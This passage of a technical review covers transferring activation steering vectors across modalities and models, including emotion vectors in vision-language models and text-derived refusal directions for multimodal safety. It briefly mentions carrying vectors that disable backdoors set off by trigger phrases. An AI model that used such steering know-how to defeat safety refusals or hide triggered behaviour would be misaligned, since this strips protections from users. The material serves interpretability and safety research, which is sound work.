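A cleaner test takes both kinds of vector from the same model, adds them to the same image tokens and compares the results. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, did this for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. (They also carried emotion vectors between these models, which takes a fitted map.)

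They used three sets of generated stories, two sets of face photographs, and two sets of synthetic pictures, one of portraits and one of scenes that evoke an emotion. For each emotion, they averaged activations from about two thirds of the way through the language model, using the later tokens of each story or all the tokens of each image. They then subtracted the average over the six emotions, removed the main directions in which neutral examples vary, and rescaled the result to length one.

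The text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Xing and colleagues then added them to the image tokens while the models looked at new faces:

h′ = h + s ρ̄ v

Here ρ̄ is the average length of an activation at that layer, and s is +0.5 or −0.5, so the push is half as long as a typical activation. In Qwen3-VL, image vectors raised the log-probability of the injected emotion by 4.96 on average and lowered those of the other five by 1.43. If the logarithms are natural, the injected emotion became about 140 times as likely. With a negative s, the pattern reversed. Random vectors of the same length and vectors perpendicular to the emotion vectors had almost no effect, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the result.

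Text vectors had similar effects in all three models, raising the injected emotion and lowering its competitors, even though they came from stories and were applied only to image tokens. Emotion steering was fairly selective. In Qwen3-VL, it changed the predicted emotion for 47% of the faces in one collection and the predicted gender for 2%. When the model explained an answer, it described facial cues that fitted the injected emotion, which suggests the vector affects more than the choice of a single word.

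At half the length of an activation, though, both vectors may be changing the answer nearly as much as steering can. They would then look alike even if one were better. Comparing them at several smaller strengths would show whether the text vector needs a greater strength to produce the same result.

Xing and colleagues also tested whether the text and image vectors differ by a consistent rotation. They fitted a rotation to five emotions and applied it to the sixth. For three of the four image sources, the cosine for the sixth emotion was 0.29 to 0.53, and all 27 comparisons exceeded a threshold based on shuffled emotions. For the fourth, a face collection called RAF-DB, the cosine was only 0.08 to 0.21. The held-out emotion isn't fully independent of the others, because each vector starts as a difference from the six-emotion average. Before rescaling, the six vectors sum to zero, so any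 five determine the sixth. The comparison with shuffled emotions is therefore more informative than the cosines.

RAF-DB also shows that a text vector can look better or worse depending on which pictures were used to make the native vector it is compared with. In RAF-DB's vectors, disgust is closer to happiness and fear is closer to anger, while most other sources pair disgust with anger and fear with surprise. Changing the source of the examples altered the relations between the emotions more than changing the model did.

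### Refusal and the modality gap

Safety is an obvious use for text vectors, because harmful requests are far easier to collect as text than as pictures. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) averaged a model's activations at the last input token for harmful text requests that it refuses, then subtracted the average for harmless ones that it accepts to get a refusal direction. They then asked the models to caption harmful and harmless pictures, and counted the answers that contained stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry".

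Their first method amplifies whatever component an activation already has along the refusal direction d, where d has length one:

h′ = h + α⟨h, d⟩d

In most layers of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5, this made the models refuse harmful pictures more often than harmless ones. But it also made them refuse many harmless pictures. At layer 10 of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of the harmless pictures.

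The cause is the modality gap. If m is the average activation when the prompt contains an image, then

⟨h, d⟩ = ⟨m, d⟩ + ⟨h − m, d⟩

Only ⟨h − m, d⟩ depends on what the image shows. In these models, activations for all image prompts tend to point along the refusal direction, so ⟨m, d⟩ is positive and can dominate the sum. When it does, the formula pushes the activations for every image towards refusal.

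This constant offset cancels in the steering vector, but it affects any method that uses an activation to set the steering strength. Ordinary steering avoids this problem because it adds the same αv every time. It can still fail if the offset puts image activations in a region where the model responds differently to adding αv.

The remedy, MARS, estimates the offset without any safety-related pictures. D'Incà and colleagues average the activations for randomly coloured images to get μ, and subtract it before measuring the component along d. They also set the strength from the distance r between the centred activation and the nearer of two averages, one for accepted and one for refused text requests. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their formulas reduce to

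h′ = h + r d if ⟨h − μ, d⟩ > 0, and h′ = h otherwise

MARS therefore switches its steering vector on or off based on the component along d, which does not affect the steering strength. MARS chooses the layer using text data and the coloured images, so it needs no harmful pictures at any stage. The next table shows refusal rates for captioning and accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of exam questions with images, without and with MARS. All values are percentages.

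| Model | Harmless pictures refused | Harmful pictures refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Subtracting μ is essential for some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of harmless pictures and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%. Gemma 3 refused only 4.0%, but it also caught fewer harmful pictures, and its accuracy on a harder version of MMMU fell from 26.6% to 17.2%.

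Even with the correction, InternVL3.5 refused one harmless picture in ten, which is a lot for a model meant for everyday use. D'Incà and colleagues describe Qwen3.5's over-refusal as modest. It refused almost no harmless pictures in the captioning test, but it lost 12.6 points on MMMU. Plain coloured images may be a good reference for photos with a short request but not for exam questions full of text and diagrams.

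The direction also works on video. On a benchmark that pairs harmful videos with innocent-looking prompts, MARS raised the refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. Because the text alone gives the models little reason to refuse, these results show that a text-derived direction can respond to visual content. They don't show that steering image tokens alone would be enough, since MARS steers every token position in the prompt and the first token of the answer. D'Incà and colleagues compare MARS with other safety methods but not with a refusal vector made from pictures, so it is unknown how much of such a vector's effect the text-derived direction recovers.

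### Models that generate both text and images

The studies described so far used models that only read images. Zeng and colleagues used models that also generate them, one token at a time, with the same weights that generate text, so they could test transfer in both directions. They made text and image vectors for eight concepts and added them to the tokens the model was generating. Recovery in UniAR's middle layers averaged 84% on images and 74% on text, and the table breaks down these averages.

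| Concept | Cosine of text and image vectors | Recovery, text vector on images | Recovery, image vector on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Old or young | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Dirty or clean | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaotic or peaceful | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Large or small | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Near or far | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Red or blue | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
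| Right or left | −0.02 | 0.07 | no working native vector |

The 84% average includes left and right, while the 74% average excludes them because the native text vector barely steered for those concepts. Without left and right, text vectors recovered about 95% of the native effect on images, so the gap between the two directions is wider than it first appears.

Steering toward left or right failed almost everywhere in all three models. The only native vector with moderate success was UniAR's image vector, so in most settings there was no native effect for a carried vector to reproduce. The extraction method may be partly to blame. Moving an object across a picture mainly changes which image tokens represent it, and averaging over all the tokens removes much of that difference. The text test is also hard because describing a day in the city gives the models little occasion to mention left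 or right. Gan and colleagues' success with spatial relations doesn't contradict this result, since their vector didn't have to steer toward a particular side.

Size vectors transferred well from text to images but poorly from images to text. The image pairs may be one reason. To show "large", the editing model made an object tower over its surroundings, and to show "near", it made the object fill most of the frame. Both edits enlarge the object in the picture, so an image vector for size may partly encode closeness and convey little about size when applied to text.

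Text vectors steered images better in UniAR than in Emu3.5 or Liquid. Recoveries exceeded 100% in Emu3.5 and Liquid, but the native image vectors in those models were weak. Multiplying the average recovery in the middle layers by the average native score gives text vectors a steering score of about 0.55 in both models, compared with 0.70 in UniAR. Image vectors worked less well on text in Emu3.5 and Liquid, with recoveries of 59% and 39% in the middle layers, though these rose to 87% and 91% in later layers.

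Zeng and colleagues suspect that the image tokens explain UniAR's advantage. UniAR's tokens come from an encoder trained to match images with language, while those of Emu3.5 and Liquid come from encoders trained to reconstruct pixels. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training data.

Carried vectors usually had to be applied at greater strength. For each setting, the researchers chose a range of strengths that ends just after the output begins to break down. On images, the range for text vectors was 1.5 times as wide as for image vectors in UniAR, and about three times as wide in Emu3.5 and Liquid. Recovery compares each vector over its own range, so reusing a text vector at the native vector's strength would probably produce a smaller effect. Output quality also drops before the output breaks down completely. At the strength where text steering worked best, the text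 kept only about three quarters of its normal fluency score.

Text vectors worked best on images in the middle layers of all three models. *Process then Retrieve* (2026), which studies models that read images, offers a possible explanation. Word tokens carry much less meaning than image tokens when they enter such a model, and the early layers mostly process the text before the model combines it with the image. A text vector from an early layer may therefore come from text the model has not finished processing. However, the middle layers' advantage is small in Zeng and colleagues' results, and image vectors applied to text worked best in UniAR's early layers.

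Some concepts that belong to one modality had recognisable effects in the other. A vector for formal rather than colloquial language put the people in UniAR's images in suits and dress shoes. A vector for French rather than English produced mansard roofs and posters with invented French-looking words. In the other direction, a vector for low image resolution made the text short and vague. One description shrank from 65 words to 36, while other vectors of the same size, including random ones, gave answers of 57 to 73 words. Such examples are hard to score, but they make it less likely that the vectors merely encode the name of a concept.

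### Why an earlier study found transfer in only one direction

Zeng and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wang and Li (2026), in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* As they describe it, Wang and Li found that text vectors transfer well to image generation but that image vectors struggle to steer text. The designs differ in several ways:

| | Wang and Li | Zeng and colleagues |
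|---|---|---|
| Main model | BAGEL | UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid |
| Weights for text and images | mostly separate | shared |
| Material for image vectors | text inputs | edited pictures |
| Text output | short answers to questions | free descriptions |

BAGEL has one set of transformer weights for understanding and another for generating images, and the two interact only through attention. It generates images by gradually removing noise instead of predicting one token after another. Moving a vector from one set of weights to the other therefore means adding it to a network that was trained differently.

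Training experiments also suggest that shared weights matter. Kang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a skill in either image understanding or image generation and checked whether the same skill improved in the other. It improved consistently in models with a fully shared transformer and a single visual encoder, but little or not at all in loosely coupled models. These experiments tested learning rather than steering, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

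Separate weights can't fully explain the limited transfer to text, because Wang and Li also found it in models that generate everything token by token. The type of output probably matters too. Zeng and colleagues made an image vector for camera height and asked UniAR to complete a sentence about where a shot was taken from. The vector raised the probability of "below" from 3.7% to 12.8% and lowered that of "above" from 21.1% to 4.7%, but the most likely next word never changed, so a test that only counts changed answers would show no effect.

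The two studies also disagree less than it appears from their summaries, because both found transfer easier from text to images than from images to text. Averaged over all models, layers and concepts, Zeng and colleagues' recovery was 1.04 from text to images and 0.68 from images to text. Wang and Li found little transfer from images to text, whereas Zeng and colleagues found a good deal, most of all in UniAR.

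### Cosine similarity and transfer

The studies of emotions and of image generation appear to disagree about cosine similarity. Xing and colleagues conclude that vectors can have similar effects without a high cosine similarity, while Zeng and colleagues find that text and image vectors transfer better when they point in more similar directions.

The results conflict much less when the cosines are compared with chance. Two random vectors with d dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096. The emotion study's cosines of 0.15 to 0.31 are therefore low compared with 1 but 10 to 20 standard deviations above chance. They also fall within the range of 0.14 to 0.60 that Zeng and colleagues found for five of their eight concepts in UniAR, most of which transferred well.

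This chance level is somewhat too low because it assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If the vectors effectively used only 100 directions, the standard deviation would be 0.1, and a cosine of 0.15 would no longer stand out. The cosine between vectors for unrelated concepts, such as happiness in text and size in images, would be a better baseline.

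A simple model explains how vectors with a low cosine can steer equally well. Suppose that the model's behaviour depends on a single direction u. The text and image vectors, each of length one, have components t and i along u, and the rest of each vector has no effect. If those remainders are unrelated to each other, then for small pushes of equal strength

cosine = t · i

recovery on images = t / i

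With t = i = 0.5, the cosine is 0.25, but the text vector works exactly as well as the native one. With t = i = 0.15, the cosine is about 0.02, which is hard to tell from chance, and recovery is still 100%.

An experiment by Zeng and colleagues supports the idea that much of a vector is irrelevant. They averaged text vectors with random vectors of the same length. The result has a cosine of about 0.71 with the original, so half of its squared length is noise. Its steering score on text was 0.50, only about 10% lower than the pure text vector's 0.56. The image vector scored 0.47.

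Under the same model, cosine and recovery should rise together when the native vectors are about equally good for every concept, because i stays constant and a larger t raises both. If their quality varies, a weak native vector lowers the cosine but raises the recovery. The results fit this fairly well. In UniAR, where native image vectors steer strongly, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery on images was 0.76. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, where they are weak, it was −0.27 and −0.12. For recovery on text, where Emu3.5 and Liquid have stronger native vectors, it was 0.47 and 0.69. But each correlation uses seven concepts at three depths, and results for the same concept at neighbouring depths are hardly independent, so even the stronger correlations are uncertain.

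For individual concepts, the cosine between image and text vectors can be a very poor guide to how well they transfer. In UniAR, the vectors for depth (near versus far) had a cosine of 0.03, yet recovery was 0.85 on images and 0.96 on text. Colour had the highest cosine, 0.60, but its image vector recovered only 0.47 on text.

*Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) suggests another reason a good match may not be enough. The study uses one task to teach a new concept to a model that handles both images and text, varying where in the network the concept enters, then measures whether the model can use it in the other task. Concepts that entered a part only one task uses did not carry over, however well their representations matched there. A steering vector may face the same limit. Even if its direction is right at the layer where it is added, it can only affect the other modality if later computations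 for that modality read from the same place.

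## Experiments that fit a map between two activation spaces

Separately trained models have no connector whose derivative could carry a steering vector from one to the other. A researcher can still transfer the vector if the same items, such as words or pictures, have vectors in both activation spaces. The researcher fits a map that sends each item's vector in model A close to its vector in model B, then applies it to the steering vector, which was not used to fit the map.

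### Rotations, linear maps and curved ones

Let the matrix X hold model A's vectors, one item per row, and let Y hold model B's vectors for the same items, with the average row subtracted from each. The Procrustes map is the rotation, with reflections allowed, that brings X closest to Y. It comes from a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches and a second rotation:

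YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, and R = UVᵀ

Dropping the scaling factors Σ leaves only the rotation R, and applying R to δ gives Rδ, the steering vector for model B. With n items, the data determine R on at most n − 1 dimensions, or on at most the number of dimensions in the narrower model if that is smaller.

The ridge map minimises the squared error without having to be a rotation:

W = Yᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹X

A ridge map W can stretch some directions, shrink others and shear the space. The penalty λ keeps it from fitting noise, and researchers choose λ by testing predictions on held-out items. As λ grows, W approaches a multiple of YᵀX, whose singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ. The rotation is UVᵀ, which has the same singular vectors but drops Σ, so a heavily penalised ridge map and a rotation tend to behave alike.

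Suppose model B represents concepts exactly as A does, except that its first coordinate is twice as large and its second half as large. If the items spread evenly in A, the best rotation changes nothing. It sends the vector (1, 1) to (1, 1) when the right answer is (2, 0.5), and these have a cosine similarity of 0.86. A ridge map with a small penalty gets it right. So does the whiten-rotate-recolour map:

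W = C_B^(1/2) R C_A^(−1/2)

Here C_A and C_B are the covariances of the two sets of vectors. The right factor rescales A's vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, R rotates them, and the left factor gives them B's covariance.

Non-linear maps can also bend the space. The ICML paper *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* used learned maps to carry vectors for refusing harmful prompts and disabling backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, describe these maps as autoencoders and affine maps, trained on each task's own data in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

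If the map F is nonlinear, the carried vector F(h + δ) − F(h) depends on the activation h, which it does not when F is linear. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this dependence by mapping the activations for individual prompts and then recomputing the mean difference in model B. They tried a kernel map, which predicts a new activation's counterpart from the most similar activations in the fitting data. It explained only 0.05 more of the variance than a ridge map and carried refusal steering no better.

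| Map | What it can change | Data in the experiments below |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | direction only | 1,446 words, or 3,000 pictures |
| Whiten-rotate-recolour | direction, and the spread along each model's axes | the same, plus a setting tuned on held-out words |
| Ridge | any linear change | 5,400 questions, or 6,000 words |
| Kernel | curved changes | 5,400 questions |

None of these maps needs labels for the concept, but they all need matched items. It also matters whether the items are activations or readout directions. A map M fitted on activations carries a steering vector forward as Mδ. Sadeghi and Becker carry a probe w from A to B with the transpose of the reverse map, because

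wᵀh_A ≈ wᵀ(M_{B→A} h_B) = (M_{B→A}ᵀ w)ᵀ h_B

The two rules agree for a rotation, which is one reason to fit a rotation. Murphy and Brostow mostly fit their maps on J-lens vectors, which are readouts. They then add the mapped readout as a steering vector, as one would with a native J-lens vector.

### Testing on concepts outside the fit

A map can closely match the items it was fitted on without capturing any correspondence between the two models. Xing and colleagues used face photographs to make vectors for six emotions in Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, then rotated the Ministral-3 vectors onto the Qwen3-VL ones. The average cosine similarity after the fit was 0.99, but it was still 0.87 when they replaced Qwen3-VL's vectors with random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a rotation can bring almost any six vectors close to any other six. When they fitted the rotation on five emotions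 and tested it on the sixth, the similarity was 0.23 for the real vectors and 0.00 for the random ones.

The data used to fit the map also has to exclude close relatives of the test concept. Fitting on "elephants" is nearly the same as fitting on "elephant", so Murphy and Brostow drop every word that shares a stem with a test word. For image classifiers, they also drop neighbouring categories in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

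A change in behaviour isn't enough to show that a map has carried a steering direction over correctly. Armstrong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Syed that used ridge regression to map a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed the models' behaviour, but so did random directions and directions perpendicular to it, by about as much.

### Text models and the reach of the fitting data

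In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a least-squares map on the output weights of 100,000 tokens. They then used it to carry hidden-layer steering vectors for refusal, flattery and other behaviours from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version. The method takes little compute because it needs no activations, but it assumes that hidden layers use roughly the same coordinates as the output layer.

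That assumption is less accurate in layers closer to the input. Murphy and Brostow measured how closely a carried vector's side effects on other words matched those of the receiving model's own vector of the same kind. For ridge maps between output weights, the rank correlation was 0.68 in the middle and late layers but only 0.44 to 0.48 at 20% to 33% of the depth. For maps between J-lens vectors, it stayed at 0.85 to 0.86 in those earlier layers.

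Other early results are uneven. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) carried vectors that control the output language between two sizes of Gemma 2. For Bulgarian, the smaller model's own vector worked 31% of the time, while the carried vector worked 1% of the time. For Czech, the figures were 42% and 2%. Vectors for more common languages transferred better.

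In 2026 Ayushi Agarwal published a systematic study of all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports headline win rates of 71.0% for carried vectors, 68.0% for native ones and 65.7% for a baseline. The difference between carried and native vectors was not significant (p = 0.14). Because the three rates are so close, they hardly show how much steering there was to transfer.

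Armstrong and colleagues give the best account of why results vary so much. They took 11 text models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and fitted ridge maps between every ordered pair, changing only the prompts used for the fit. In one test, they carried over a refusal direction and counted how often it made the receiving model refuse harmless requests. In two others, they carried over a readout for correct answers and used it to choose between options on the question sets ARC and TruthfulQA. The table gives recovery in percent. A negative value means the carried readout chose worse than the model does without it.

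| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 |
| The same, with a kernel map | 54 | 27 | 74 |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts from the task | 102 | 88 | 98 |
| Ordinary questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 |
| School mathematics problems only | 2 | −66 | 15 |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise recovery from 54% to 102%. Random directions carried through the general map recovered almost nothing.

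The explanation is what Armstrong and colleagues call coverage. Let s² measure how much the fitting data vary along some direction in model A. Ridge regression keeps a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of a vector's component along that direction, so it nearly deletes components along which the data hardly vary. The coverage score c is the length of δ after this shrinkage, divided by its length before. If the two models really do correspond linearly on the data, the angle θ between the expected carried vector and the native one satisfies

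sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. The general map had c = 0.88 for refusal, which allows an error of 28 degrees even when κ = 1. The extra prompts raised c to 0.995 and cut that to 6 degrees. Across all the refusal tests, recovery averaged 99% when c was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8. The score can be computed from model A alone, but it can't tell which pairs of models correspond well. Under the general map, its correlation with recovery across pairs was −0.05.

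Coverage depends on the exact form of the prompts. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but the fitting data contained no candidate answers, and the correctness readout is applied to a question followed by one. Weak coverage may also explain part of Sadeghi and Becker's results, since they fitted their maps on neutral text. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's above-chance performance, while carried mean differences kept less of their steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs. But nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

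A map may not be worth fitting even if it works perfectly. The 32 extra prompts that fixed refusal transfer were also enough to build a refusal vector directly in the receiving model, with 97% of the full effect. Carrying is more useful when the receiving model would otherwise need labelled examples. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that their carried ARC readout is worth about 25 labelled questions.

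Murphy and Brostow tested 56 pairs of text models from different families. They fitted each map on the J-lens vectors of 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. In the middle layers, the rotated vector made the chosen word the top prediction 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for ridge and 98.2% for the native vector. Ridge did better on side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for the rotation. The paper reports that the rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map, but this figure is a ratio of two correlations and doesn't measure how much of the steering effect is kept.

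A rotation fitted on activations for single words also carried seven character traits between instruction-tuned models, with 57% of the native effect on average (95% interval: 38% to 78%). Isolated words probably cover such traits poorly, so an obvious next step is to add a few conversations to the fit.

### From text models into Qwen3-VL's image patches

For the test on Qwen3-VL-2B, Murphy and Brostow took J-lens vectors from the middle layers of four language models. Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-12B and OLMo-2-13B accept only text, while Gemma-3-12B also accepts images. They fitted a map between each model's vectors and Qwen3-VL's own patch vectors for the same 1,446 words, then tested each map on 24 swaps such as dog to elephant.

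| Vector added to every patch | New object named |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL's own | 99% |
| Rotated from a language model | 87% |
| Carried by ridge | 84% |
| Rotated, using only 300 dimensions | 74% |
| Rotated from GloVe word vectors | 51% |

Each map ran at its own tuned strength, and a three-point difference over 24 swaps is too small to rank the maps. At the lower of the two strengths, where ridge had done better, whitening raised the rotation's score from 72% to 82%.

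GloVe vectors come from counting which words occur near each other, with no language model involved, yet they still succeeded about half the time. A good part of the 87% success rate must therefore depend on which words have similar meanings, which almost any set of word vectors captures. The comparison at 300 dimensions shows that J-lens vectors add something beyond this. Larger receivers did slightly worse, with ridge maps scoring 77% on both the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL. The main text attributes both figures to rotations, but according to the appendix the rotations ran only on the 2B version.

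Much of the paper's case for J-lens vectors rests on comparing them with activations. The paper fitted two rotations using the same 512 words. The first matched J-lens vectors in the two models and named the new object in 80% of tests. The second matched each word's average activation in the language model to the average patch activation over photos whose captions mention the word, and it succeeded in 41%. But most of a photo captioned "dog" shows other things, so its average patch activation is a poor target for the word. In a second comparison on 155 objects, J-lens vectors scored 58%, activations from cluttered photos 33%, and activations from clean crops of single objects 47%, so clean crops closed more than half of the gap between cluttered photos and J-lens vectors. For a concept with good example pictures, activations may be nearly as good a basis for a map as Jacobians.

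Murphy and Brostow tested whether the rotated vectors do more than force a name into the answer by asking about attributes, such as whether the object is alive or has wheels. On questions where the old and new objects have different right answers, the model steered with rotated vectors answered as it would for a real photo of the new object 74% of the time. It did so 6% of the time without steering, and 17% to 21% of the time when they just wrote the new object's name in the prompt.

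Adding a vector such as elephant minus dog still made Qwen3-VL name the new object (the elephant) on 38% of unrelated photos and 26% of plain grey images. The vector works much better when the old object (the dog) is in the image, but part of its effect doesn't depend on the image.

The map has little practical value for steering Qwen3-VL. Fitting it requires Qwen3-VL's own Jacobian vectors for more than a thousand words, and the same computation would give the native vector for "elephant", which works better. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a model trained only on text arranges words much as a vision encoder's output sensitivities do.

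### An image generator and classifiers that never saw text

SDXL draws pictures from a written prompt, which two CLIP text encoders convert into vectors. Murphy and Brostow mapped J-lens vectors from four text-only models into the space of these vectors, fitting on 6,980 words. Given the prompt "a photo of a wardrobe" and a vector for fish minus wardrobe, SDXL drew a fish.

Across 60 such swaps, the new object appeared in 55% of pictures with a rotation, 60% with whitening and 66% with ridge. SDXL's own vector reached 89%, so the rotation's recovery was 62%. On 229 further kinds of object, the rotation reached only 26% and ridge 32%. This is a weaker test of crossing modalities than the Qwen3-VL test, because the vectors go into text encoders and the picture changes because the rest of SDXL generates it from those encoders' output.

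In a stricter test, Murphy and Brostow paired 19 image classifiers, trained only to sort photos into 1,000 numbered categories, with 23 language models. Pulling a classifier's category weights back through its layers gives a J-lens vector for each category. They fitted the maps on fewer than 600 category names and tested them on 120 others, measuring how far each vector raised the target category's score relative to all other categories, in natural-log units.

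| Direction | Rotation | Ridge | Native vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to classifier | 3.1 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| Classifier to language model | 3.1 | 3.7 | 15.7 |

All 437 pairs transferred in both directions, and rotations fitted on shuffled pairs had almost no effect. An effect of 3.1 multiplies the target's relative odds by about 22, but the native vector has a much larger effect. The rotation recovered 23% of that effect in transfers into the classifiers and 20% in transfers into the language models. About two thirds of the increase also went to the target's siblings in WordNet, so a vector for one breed of dog mostly made dogs in general more likely. The target ranked above all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

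The rotation reached about 85% of ridge's effect here, but this is weaker evidence about rotations than it seems. Cross-validation selected very large penalties for ridge, and with penalties that large, ridge can do little that a rotation can't. There were so few category names to fit on that both maps may simply have had too little data.

These results again show how much recovery depends on the native vector's effect. When Murphy and Brostow carried ordinary activations from classifiers to language models, recovery was 44%, more than twice the figure for J-lens vectors. But the native activation vector had an effect of only 6.9, so the carried vector raised the target by about 3.0, almost exactly as much as the rotated J-lens vector.

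Transfer was much stronger between video classifiers. A rotation fitted on 318 human actions, such as playing the guitar, carried steering vectors for the other 80 actions between six families of model, including one built from convolutions instead of attention. On average, steering changed the top prediction to the intended action in roughly half of the clips or more, compared with at most 0.2% for shuffled maps. The rotation had 98% of the effect of ridge regression. These models share a modality and a list of categories, so the low recovery between classifiers and language models is probably due more to what the models learned than to their architecture.

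### Encoders without a semantic output

Computing J-lens vectors requires an output score to differentiate, such as a classifier's category scores or a language model's word scores, but many image encoders output only features. Murphy and Brostow trained a linear classifier on top of each of two such encoders, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. They then measured how many of a category's ten nearest neighbours were the same in the encoder and in a language model, on a scale where 0 is chance. Activations scored 0.215 and J-lens vectors 0.140. J-lens vectors from encoders with randomly reset layers and a freshly trained classifier scored 0.174, so the trained layers seem to have contributed nothing to the agreement in J-lens vectors.

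CLIP and SigLIP2 have a text encoder whose word vectors can serve as output weights. But once the researchers removed the similarity that came from the text encoder, little agreement remained in the image encoder's J-lens vectors. They conclude that this kind of alignment requires a model with a semantic readout trained end to end.

Their results with V-JEPA 2 complicate that conclusion. Its encoder learned by predicting hidden parts of videos, and its developers then froze it and trained a small attention-based classifier on top. J-lens vectors pulled back through that classifier transferred to and from supervised video models about as well as vectors transferred between the supervised models. So transfer doesn't require an encoder trained on the labels. It may only require a head more capable than a single linear layer, although the DINO tests compared encoders with language models, while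 the V-JEPA 2 tests compared video models with each other.

These results matter less for connectors in practice than they might seem to, because CLIP lacks useful word scores for its patches only when used alone. Inside LLaVA, the connector and language model supply them. The tests also measured only similarity and did not add any carried vectors. Activations in the same encoders did align with language models, so a map fitted on activations might still work where one fitted on J-lens vectors fails.

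### When a rotation is enough

Murphy and Brostow show that a rotation is exactly right if and only if the two models respond to steering in the same way. To first order, adding a unit vector towards word s changes the score of word t in proportion to

v_tᵀ v_s / ‖v_s‖

The inner products between J-lens vectors therefore determine all the side effects. In one model, a push towards "dog" might raise "puppy" a lot and "carburetor" hardly at all. Let X and Y hold the centred J-lens vectors of two models. If Y is a rotated copy of X, scaled by c, then every inner product grows by the same factor:

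YYᵀ = c²XXᵀ

The reverse also holds. Inner products determine a set of vectors up to a rotation, so if the side effects match and the vectors have the same relative lengths, some rotation must map one set onto the other.

This tells you when a rotation works, but not why two models should respond alike. In practice, their responses match only roughly. On a scale where 1 means an exact rotation, late layers of different language models scored 0.77, compared with 0.40 when the words were shuffled. The paper conjectures that models trained on data from the same world learn the same relations between concepts.

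They also argue that ridge gains its small advantage by rescaling axes rather than shearing, because whitening closes most of the gap. The evidence doesn't settle this. If Y = XMᵀ for any invertible M, any shear in M also changes B's covariance, so the whitened map can reproduce M exactly. The success of whitening does show that each model's own covariance can supply the correction, which is useful when there are too few matched items for a good ridge fit.

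### Emotion vectors between multimodal models

Xing and colleagues carried their six emotion vectors between Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. All three language models have activations of 4,096 numbers, so a vector from one fits into another without conversion. But vectors for the same emotion in Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL had a cosine similarity of 0.00, as one would expect if the two models use unrelated coordinates.

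They ran the same 3,000 pictures through both models and fitted a rotation to the averaged image-token activations. One version used neutral faces and the other ordinary ImageNet photos, so neither fit used the emotion vectors or their labels. The rotation raised the cosine similarity from 0.00 to 0.70 with the faces and 0.47 with the ImageNet photos. The next table shows how much the carried vectors increased the log-probability of the intended emotion when added to the receiving model's image tokens.

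| From → to | Unchanged | Face map | ImageNet map | Native vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 → Qwen3-VL | 0.04 | 4.11 | 3.33 | 4.96 |
| Qwen3-VL → Ministral-3 | 0.06 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 1.29 |
| Ministral-3 → InternVL3.5 | 0.05 | 1.52 | 1.15 | 2.19 |
| InternVL3.5 → Ministral-3 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| InternVL3.5 → Qwen3-VL | 4.83 | 4.46 | 3.89 | 4.96 |
| Qwen3-VL → InternVL3.5 | 2.11 | 1.98 | 1.58 | 2.19 |

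In the four rows with Ministral-3, unchanged vectors had no effect. The map fitted on faces recovered 69% to 89% of the native effect, and the one fitted on ImageNet recovered 52% to 67%. Faces are better fitting data for emotions in faces, as expected from their coverage. Using more pictures also helped. With only 100 faces, the cosine similarity between Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL was 0.38.

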